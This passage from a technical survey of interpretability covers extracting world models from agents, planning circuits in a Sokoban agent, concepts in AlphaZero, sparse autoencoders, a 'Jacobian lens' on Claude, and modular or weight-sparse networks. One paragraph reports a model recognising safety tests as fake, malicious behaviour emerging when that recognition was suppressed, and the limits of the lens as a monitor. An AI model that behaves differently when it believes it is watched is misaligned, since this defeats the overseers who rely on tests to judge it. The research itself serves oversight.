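Richens and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They aim to recover how the environment actually works, and they do not claim that the agent plans with the extracted model. They add that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether true or false. Knowing the agent's beliefs would be more useful to an overseer, but it is hard to check from behaviour alone whether its choices are nearly optimal in this sense.

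Many agents also cannot take part in such a test. The Sokoban player, for example, has only one task and no input through which anyone could offer it a bet.

Later papers extend the theorem and show how much it depends on the choice of goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves versions for agents that choose partly at random and for agents that cannot see the full state. The bets in the proof require little skill. The agent only has to know which bet is better, and after its first action it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually return to the right square. Cifuentes concedes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals concern what the agent observes and not the true states, an optimal agent may not need to know the environment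 at all, for instance when every state looks the same.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents can meet the theorem's main condition. They show that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, with a tighter guarantee. In an experiment with goals of depth 100, their limit on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. But certifying a transition requires its true probability or a good estimate of it, so an auditor can only certify knowledge they already have.

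Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. A robot that keeps walking into a wall may plan badly, or its model may have no wall. Its behaviour on those goals cannot show which explanation is right. The agents in their experiments planned with explicit world models built from samples, so the results do not test whether a network without an explicit model contains the same knowledge.

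### Reading the world from an agent's values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, a paper that Richens co-wrote, use more than an agent's choices. Many agents learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a state. For an agent with several goals, the Q-value of action a in state s for goal g should satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ].

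The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The term in brackets is the value of reaching s′ for that goal, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the world to find Q. Letcher and colleagues instead take Q as given and search for the transition probabilities P that fit it, a method they call P-learning.

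Q-values for one goal may not be enough to determine where an action leads. Suppose an action can lead to three states, worth 10, 7 and 4 for some goal, and its Q-value is 7. The action may always lead to the second state, or it may lead to the first and third states half the time each. A second goal, for which the same states are worth 2, 9 and 2, can distinguish these cases, because the action's Q-value for that goal is 9 if it always leads to the second state and 2 if it never does. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without randomness, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. In a finite world with arbitrary randomness, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

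In practice, far fewer goals than the theory requires can be enough. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, agents trained on only four goals, all about the position of the fingertip. Their Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching a given joint speed, although the original agents had never pursued a goal involving speed. Agents that earned more reward tended to have more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation between reward and error of −0.98.

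This is good evidence that agents can contain knowledge beyond what they display. But P-learning works from the network's outputs, and it still needs researchers to describe the states. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it in very large environments, and it does not cover agents that see only part of the state or learn no Q-values.

### Do capable networks arrive at the same order?

Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents to drive a car up a hill, one with goals about position and the other with goals about velocity. Measured by squared error, the models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Some of this agreement may come from using the same extraction method, but the result suggests that agents with different goals can learn similar knowledge. It does not show whether the two networks store that knowledge in similar ways.

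Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that capable models converge on similar representations. They compared networks by checking which inputs each one represents as similar. Vision models that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did, and better language models resembled vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that large networks are more likely to find them. But the agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open how to interpret the gap.

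Later tests have given mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which would be very difficult if the two had little structure in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues report that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

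Even complete convergence of this kind would not solve the rotation problem. Rotating the axes leaves all distances unchanged, so two networks could have exactly the same similarities between images of the ball even if neither had a unit for size. Convergence would still help, because a description recovered from one agent could guide the search for a description of the next.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues take a more pessimistic view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared small networks that draw almost identical pictures but differ internally. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and the software bred new networks from the ones that drew them. The others learned to reproduce the finished pictures in the usual way, through small calculated adjustments to their connections. In a Picbreeder network that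 draws a skull, changing one connection could open and close the mouth. Similar changes in the conventionally trained network tended to distort several parts of the picture at once.

Kumar and colleagues call the second condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because separate features interfere. The researchers suspect large models have the same problem, but their direct evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single image. The Picbreeder networks also came from a long search guided by human taste, which may have favoured networks whose parts people could vary in meaningful ways.

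If Kumar and colleagues are right, there may be no tidy structure for a decoder to find. A researcher might identify one piece of a concept and miss the others, and an intervention that works in one situation could fail or cause harm in another. Similar structures should appear in different capable agents if Huh and colleagues are right, and should appear more reliably as the agents learn more tasks.

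The two hypotheses can both be true, because networks may represent the same inputs as similar even if the computations behind those representations are disorderly. The evidence for both comes mainly from systems other than agents that learn by acting. The convergence argument applies only weakly to an agent trained on a single game, since many representations can serve one task equally well. Yet Bush and colleagues found orderly plans in the Sokoban agent, which was trained on only one game, so useful structure can arise without training on many tasks.

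## Reading the representations of a trained agent

Researchers have probably examined the Sokoban player more closely than any other agent that learned from reward alone. Bush and colleagues found plans in its activations, and a later study traced how the weights of a similar network build and discard plans. The two studies share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, but they used separately trained networks and different methods.

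### The game and the network

Sokoban requires planning because the player can push boxes but never pull them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the agent loses 0.1 points for every move, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting how the board will change.

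The network has a memory that carries over from one move to the next. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so the three layers have 96 channels in total.

Each layer updates a square mostly from the values at that square and its eight neighbours, and it applies the same weights everywhere on the board. The layout of the memory therefore matches the layout of the game, which makes this network much easier to study than most.

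### Finding and changing plans

Bush and colleagues probed for the direction of the next push from each square, and also for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always giving that answer. They therefore scored each of the five possible answers separately and averaged the scores with equal weight.

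Probes given the network's activations for a three-by-three patch of squares did barely better than probes given the activations for a single square, although the larger patch helped a lot when the input was the raw board. The network had evidently gathered the relevant information from around the board and stored it at the square it concerned.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the arrows first marked a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked.

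These examples were chosen by hand, so Bush and colleagues also ran a more systematic test. In each of 1,000 games, they made the agent stand still for its first five turns, which gave it 15 extra passes through the network. With each batch of extra passes, the arrows matched the agent's later moves more closely, as one would expect if the network were improving a plan.

The interventions described earlier, which made the agent take a longer route, also worked at the middle layer. They succeeded in 90.1 percent of cases for the agent's own route and 72.7 percent for a box's route, compared with 29.8 and 30.9 percent for random weights. The trained weights gave almost identical results every time, but the random results varied widely. For the agent's route at the third layer, five sets of random weights averaged 27.8 percent with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must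 have succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. A comparison with a single random set could therefore have been badly misleading.

### Reading the network without probes

Taufeeque and colleagues analysed a network of the same design that had trained for two billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many stored future moves directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

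To check the labels, the researchers changed the channels at 10,000 moments of play and counted how often this made the agent switch to an action they had chosen.

| What the channels store | Number of channels | Success of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Future box movements | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future agent movements | 10 | 53.2% |
| Movements in two or more directions | 29 | not listed |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
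| Next action, copied across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not listed |
| No pattern found | 21 | not listed |

The two highest scores are the least informative because they come from channels that feed the network's choice of action almost directly. The score for agent movements is low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

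Probe-based interventions succeeded in 82.5 percent of cases for box movements but only 20.7 percent for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This improves its predictions, but changing those channels has little effect on the agent's behaviour.

Inspecting the channels also showed how the network handles two boxes that have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. It stores the later push in a separate long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel once the first push is over. The earlier probes by Bush and colleagues were not designed to find this, because they covered only the next push from each square.

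### How the network builds a plan

The network constructs a route in five steps, which overlap in time.

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate the movement channels next to them.
2. Other weights extend each path by copying its activation to the next square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker weights pass the activation to a channel for another direction, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight on.
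3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the path.
4. If a path runs into a wall, the weights that extended it carry the negative value back along it and erase it.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fourth step on a level where the path from the target ran into a dead end. Normally, the negative value at the wall spread back to the last junction, and the network found the other branch. When they forced the value at the wall to be positive, the dead-end path remained, and the network tried to route the box through the wall. They tested the fifth step on a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

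The researchers also used this description to improve the agent. It had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, and its long paths were unstable on much larger boards. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. Few interpretations of neural networks have passed this kind of test, in which researchers use their understanding to change the weights and give the network a predictable new ability.

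The agent usually prefers shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make it take the longer of two paths. The activations do not get weaker as a path gets longer. Since every move costs 0.1 points, someone who knew only the reward and the behaviour would probably have guessed, wrongly, that the network calculates the cost of each route and compares them.

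### What the Sokoban account leaves out

To measure how much of the planning happens in the 59 channels that store paths, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had carried over from the previous step. The agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. The path channels therefore matter most, but the others also contribute.

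The labels are only approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 features, such as the positions of boxes and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66 for box movements and 0.48 for channels that combine directions, which means the features account for about 44 and 23 percent of the variation, respectively.

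The 21 channels without a label had an average correlation of 0.40, not far below that of some labelled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues regard all these figures as lower bounds, since yes-or-no features cannot capture activations that grow gradually or plans that the network considers and rejects. Even so, a label such as "box right" only partly describes what a channel does.

The equations also leave out the cell state, a second part of each layer's memory. Replacing it with its average value at the start of each move reduced the agent's performance by 21 percent, so the agent can solve most levels without it but needs it for many others.

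Four more networks, trained independently, contained the same kinds of channels and the same mechanisms for extending paths and choosing between them. This solution apparently doesn't depend on accidents of training, as the codes that groups of agents invent to communicate often do. This may be partly because the network processes each channel separately before combining them, which gives individual channels a special role in the calculation and makes the rotation problem described earlier less severe.

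### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses the network to examine possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the network.

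They took concepts from the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a chess program built largely on human knowledge, and wrote 116 more of their own. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has both bishops, to complex ones, such as king safety. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions, at every layer and at many stages of the agent's training.

Many concepts became easy to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The probes' scores typically rose through the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. Probes applied to the raw board or to an untrained network scored low, so the probes were not simply calculating these concepts themselves.

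For some concepts, probes became less accurate as AlphaZero got stronger. Their accuracy in predicting Stockfish's measure of threats rose at first and then fell. AlphaZero may have developed a different concept of a threat, which would support the view of Hewitt and colleagues that superhuman systems move away from human concepts. Alternatively, it may have kept the human concept in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

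McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In the 12 where the probe's estimate was much better for White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's representation probably encodes the coming capture, while Stockfish's scoring rule evaluates the board as it stands.

McGrath and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changed the moves, and they acknowledge that probes like theirs show only correlation. This limitation matters because a probe in the Sokoban work could predict the agent's movements well and still be a poor way to control them.

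### Concepts that grandmasters did not know

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's preferences instead of labels to search for concepts that nobody had defined in advance.

In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that the preferred line often contains more of the concept than a rejected one. They looked for the simplest direction v that fits:

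minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line. The dot product v · z measures how much of the concept is present. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries sets most of them to zero. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as a plan that loses a piece, the inequality is reversed.

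This procedure produces many candidate concepts, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they showed another AI system positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it learned to play similar positions better. Then, to test for novelty, they ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network, and kept concepts whose directions carried information found only in AlphaZero's games. This novelty test is reasonable, but it may count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but seldom get the chance to use it.

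In one example, White seems to have a winning attack on the king's side of the board, and most players would capture a pawn or piece there with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. The plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only way to keep White's advantage.

In the human test, four of the world's leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions. Afterwards they chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

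This is encouraging, but all four players received the teaching, so there was no control group. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle, or to AlphaZero's style in general. A stronger study would give a second group the same amount of practice with randomly chosen AlphaZero positions, though this would be difficult because so few players are this strong.

Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them. They describe the one behind the queen's retreat as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The grandmasters apparently learned to use a representation that nobody could put precisely into words, so it is only partly readable. People can also learn a useful pattern from well-chosen examples even if AlphaZero stores the pattern differently from the direction Schut and colleagues extracted.

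### Sparse autoencoders

In a large language model, a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot interpret the model one activation at a time. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and using only a few features at once.

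A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these features. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Ax + a), x̂ = Bf + b, loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

Training adjusts A, B, a and b to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

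Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, but the penalty can distort what the autoencoder finds. Suppose a model has separate directions for "red" and "circle", at right angles, and both are present with a strength of 1. Two autoencoder features could represent them with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red circle" feature could represent the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. If red things are usually circles, the autoencoder may well learn the combined feature, even though the model treats colour and shape separately.

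The reconstruction error is also a problem, because the model's later layers use all of x, including the part that the autoencoder can't rebuild. Researchers can measure the effect by running the model on x̂ instead of x and checking how much worse its predictions become. If they are noticeably worse, the features leave out something that the model uses. Even if they are almost as good on average, the missing part could still matter in rare situations.

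### Translating activations into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced another approach, the Jacobian lens, which gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on other Claude models.

For each layer, the method calculates how a tiny change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the current word and all later ones. It averages these effects over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. Applying J to a list of activations h, followed by the model's normal output step W, gives a score for every word:

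lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and norm rescales the numbers as the model's output layer does. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. Decoders that apply the output layer directly, like those used on the Coconut model, in effect leave out J. They work well in late layers but give mostly unreadable results in earlier layers.

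In one test, Claude had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the sentence, the lens returned "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number appeared in the text. In another test, Claude silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, and the lens returned "forty" and nearby numbers.

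The researchers also asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of cases.

This success follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. In a more informative experiment, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations for a concept in a different way, by asking Claude to talk about it, and split them into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The combination made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but exchanging it worked in 59 percent of cases. Exchanging the remainder, scaled to the same size, worked in 5 percent.

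A sparse autoencoder, or another method that researchers judge by reconstruction error, could therefore rebuild 93 percent of the variance and still miss the part that determines what the model outputs about a concept.

### What the lens misses

Together, the lens directions account for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude's activations. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this part of the activations, Claude could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. So the lens covers a part of the model that matters for reasoning, but much of the computation happens elsewhere.

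In one experiment, Claude read a passage about past events and had to predict the next word. Its answer was in the past tense, so it must have used the passage's tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when Claude had to say when the events took place. A model can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show, so an overseer who sees no suspicious words cannot conclude that there is nothing to find.

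Suspicious words that do appear are more useful. In some safety tests the lens returned "fake" and "fictional", a sign that Claude had recognised that it was being tested, and suppressing these representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour. The lens returned "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write harmful code, but they already knew what was wrong with that model. Someone overseeing an unfamiliar model would also need to know how often such words appear in harmless models.

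The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. It has far more possible answers than a probe, but they still come from a list that people wrote. If a model had a concept with no human name, the lens would return the nearest words, and a reader might mistake them for a translation.

### Small games and familiar concepts

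Sokoban and chess are favourable places to look for readable representations because the rules are simple, the boards are small and experts have studied both games for a long time. Nobody has a ready list of concepts to probe for in an agent that manages a company or runs laboratory experiments, so success in games may be weak evidence that such an agent's representations can be read. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but they leave open whether the result extends to agents and environments in general.

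Some evidence comes from a less tidy environment. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only a small part of it at a time and had to find food and water, avoid predators and remember where food would grow back. When an agent died, it started again in a new world.

The agents developed a strategy the researchers had not expected. They explored in loops that returned to the starting point, much as some insects do, and later moved directly between the food sources they had found. A decoder could use an agent's activations to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead.

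This extends the evidence to a richer world, but it is weaker evidence than in Sokoban. The surprising result came from analysing the agents' paths, not their representations. The decoder was itself a recurrent network, so it may have done some of the predicting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had also trained the agents to track their own position, so the activations would be expected to contain it. They do not report testing whether changing the representations changes where the agents go.

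The work on AlphaZero better answers the complaint about familiar concepts, since Schut and colleagues did not specify what they were looking for. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* mentions an argument by Collin Burns that such methods should keep working as systems become superhuman, because they do not depend on human labels. People still have to recognise what the methods find. World-class chess players managed this in a game with clear rules and a reliable measure of success, but in most other fields it would be harder to tell a new insight from a mistake.

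The study of Claude addresses the objection about size. The lens picked out a bug in a piece of code, the function of a protein and an attempt to manipulate the model through search results, none of which belongs to a small world with a fixed list of concepts. But Claude learned from human text before any training on reward, and the lens relies on the vocabulary Claude acquired from that text. The Sokoban agent has no vocabulary, so the same method could only score its activations by their effect on four moves, and researchers would still have to work out what the activations represent.

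## Modular and sparse architectures

The Sokoban network was unusually easy to read because each part of its memory belonged to one square of the board. Designers can make other networks easier to analyze part by part, for instance by dividing them into modules or removing most of their connections. These designs restrict where information can go but don't determine what it means.

### Wiring, function and readability

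A network has modular wiring when its units form groups that are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. It has modular function when each group does a distinct job. Neither property is enough to make the network readable, because separate groups may work on the same job, and a group with its own job may do it in a way that nobody can follow.

The usual measure of modular wiring is a score named after the physicist Mark Newman. For a given division into groups, Newman's modularity is

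Q = (1/2m) · Σ [ Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m ], summed over all i and j in the same group.

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of unit i's connections, and m is the total strength of all connections in the network. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected strength between i and j if the connections were random but every unit kept its total. Q is therefore high when groups have more internal connections than expected by chance.

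Suppose two triangles are joined by a single edge and each triangle is a group. There are seven edges of strength 1, so 2m = 14. In each triangle, two corners have two connections and the third has three, so the total is 7. The sum counts each of the triangle's three edges in both directions, which gives 6, and the expected value is 7 × 7/14 = 3.5. So Q = 2 × (6 − 3.5)/14 ≈ 0.36. If all six corners formed one group, Q would be 0.

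A related measure, the normalised cut, is the fraction of each group's connections that lead outside the group, summed over all groups. Lower values mean cleaner separation. For the triangles, the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29.

A network can get a good modularity score by chance, because removing connections tends to leave clusters even in a random network. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) therefore compares trained networks with shuffled copies that have the same weights in different places. When the training data were random and the network could not learn them, removing weak connections made it look more modular, but no more modular than its shuffled copies. The paper concludes that modular wiring is a by-product of learning or memorising something, not of the training procedure alone.

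### Training for modular wiring

To encourage modules without choosing them in advance, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, made long connections expensive. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|.

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of a connection, dᵢⱼ is its length, and λ scales the penalty. In the experiments with formulas, the penalty was 21 times as large for a connection across the full width of the network as for an equally strong one that went straight to the next layer.

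Gradual adjustment can leave a neuron far from the neurons it works with, so every 200 steps the procedure also tried swapping important neurons with others in the same layer and kept any swap that reduced the penalty. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so a swap changes the network's layout without changing what it computes.

In one test, the network had to calculate y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two parallel parts, one using only x₂ and x₄ and the other only x₁ and x₃, so the structure of the task was visible in its wiring.

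Another network learned to add numbers modulo 59 and developed three separate groups of neurons. Removing any one group cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. Liu and colleagues compare the groups to voters, although a simple majority vote should survive the loss of one voter. All three groups worked on the same sum, so the modular wiring had not given them different functions.

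The penalty lowered accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, and accuracy on three simpler classification tasks stayed at 100 percent. The prediction error on formulas rose by a factor of about eleven in the worst case, though it remained low. But every experiment was small enough to run on a laptop processor within two hours, and modules that are visible in a drawing of a tiny network may be impossible to see in a large one.

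*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) encourages separation more directly. One of its methods adds a term for clustered weights to the training objective, and another starts the network with weights that are already clustered. In simple networks, these methods produced more clearly separated groups with little loss of accuracy. But a reward based only on the weights doesn't measure what the groups do, so it could just as easily produce three groups that share one job.

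Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested connection penalties on agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents moved around grids no larger than 4 by 4 squares in two dimensions or 3 by 3 by 2 in three. They earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal without hitting moving obstacles, or for reaching the correct one of two keys. Their policy networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

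Soligo and colleagues changed the penalty to encourage fewer connections. The earlier formula penalized two connections of length 1 and strength 1 as much as one of length 1 and strength 2. The new penalty is roughly log(1 + d|w|), where d is a connection's length and |w| is its strength, so the two weaker connections have a total penalty of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, while the stronger one has a penalty of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

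As the penalty increased, the networks divided into one part for each axis of movement. For example, the part that chose between left and right used the horizontal positions of objects. In the key task, both parts also kept using the information about which key was correct, because both needed it. The researchers then checked what the parts did by changing their weights before running the agent.

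Soligo and colleagues also needed a way to find modules in networks too large to inspect by eye. A standard algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q, but it worked poorly on policy networks, partly because each input connects to so many neurons. They added a second stage that merges neighbouring groups when this improves their separation or their match with groups of neurons that are active together. Including activity is sensible because weights show only how neurons are connected. On average, the second stage improved separation by 16.8 percent and the match with activity by 33.7 percent.

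The agents' success rate fell moderately as the penalty increased. In the obstacle tasks, heavily penalised networks also prioritised the goal's position over the obstacles. The penalty can therefore change the policy as well as simplify it, which is a problem if an agent that must operate safely starts to ignore obstacles. The tasks were also almost divided by axis already, because the observation listed coordinates separately and each action moved along one axis. Sokoban can't be divided this way, because a vertical push can open or block a horizontal route.

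### Modules chosen before training

Designers can also fix the number of modules and how they may interact. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) assumes that the world consists of processes that mostly run separately. Two balls, for example, barely affect each other's motion even though both are subject to gravity. Its network therefore consists of several small recurrent networks, each with its own memory.

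*Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) explains how such modules work together. At each moment, the network scores how relevant the current input is to each module and activates only the few most relevant modules. A second scoring mechanism controls what information the modules get from one another. Researchers can easily see which modules are active, but they still have to work out what those modules have learned to do.

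Mixtures of experts use a similar division inside each layer of a language model. A router sends each input to only a few of many small networks, called experts, and the rest stay idle, which saves computation. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) redesigns the router to favour experts whose activations are easier to interpret. It also cites earlier observations that individual units in mixture-of-experts models more often respond to a single concept. But *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites more recent work in which the units of ordinary mixtures of experts still responded to several unrelated things.

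Experts can also be readable models themselves. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) lists several such systems, including MOET, which uses decision trees as experts in reinforcement learning. A person can then follow both the choice of expert and the expert's decision, but each expert has to be simple enough to read.

Getting neural modules to specialise is the harder problem. If one module is slightly better at the start, the router sends it more inputs, so it learns faster and gets chosen even more often. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to prevent this, but balanced use does not guarantee sensible specialisation, since ten modules could each take a random tenth of the inputs.

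Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested modular networks on artificial data generated by known, separate rules, so that they could compare how each network divided the work among its modules with the true division. They found that modularity and sparsity helped, but networks that had to learn the division themselves fell short of what modular architectures were supposed to achieve. Since this happened even with cleanly separated rules, there is little reason to expect modules to specialise neatly without help in a complicated environment.

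Controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples can help make it modular. Training normally adjusts every weight using its gradient, which measures how changing that weight would affect the error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where a value of 1 allows the adjustment and 0 blocks it. For instance, a developer could let examples about chemistry change only one region of the network.

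The mask limits which parts of the network learn from an example, but the whole network still processes every example. A developer who uses it knows where knowledge from the labelled examples is stored, but not how the network represents that knowledge. The method also depends on the labels, because other regions can learn chemistry from any chemistry examples that have no label.

For an agent, designers can divide the reward instead. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes an agent that has to satisfy several needs in a simple grid world. Each need has its own module, which learns Q-values for that need alone, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

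chosen action = the a that maximises Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the food module gives "left" a value of 8 and "right" a value of 3, while the water module gives them 2 and 6. The totals are 10 and 9, so the agent goes left. The modules' scores show that it did so for food and that water was a close second, but not how the food module computed the 8, because that module is still an ordinary neural network.

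With this division, the agent also learned faster than a single network trained on all the needs together, coped better with changes in the environment and needed less exploration to be programmed in. The paper suggests that each module, in pursuing its own need, leads the agent to places the others would not have chosen, which gives them new experience. Readability did not reduce performance here, but the environment was a simple test case, and the method works only if designers can split the reward into sensible parts. Adding the modules' values is also a crude way to handle conflicts between their needs.

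### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models' internal connections readable. They trained models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, but did not divide the models into modules. They reasoned that when neurons have only a few connections, a neuron cannot easily take part in many unrelated calculations and a concept cannot easily spread over many neurons.

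After each training step, the procedure kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. All weights could be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed then fell gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. The researchers also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

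To measure readability, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it must close a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and the connections between them, that could still reach a loss of 0.15 when every other unit was held at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The main measure was the geometric mean of the number of connections in the 20 circuits.

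The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

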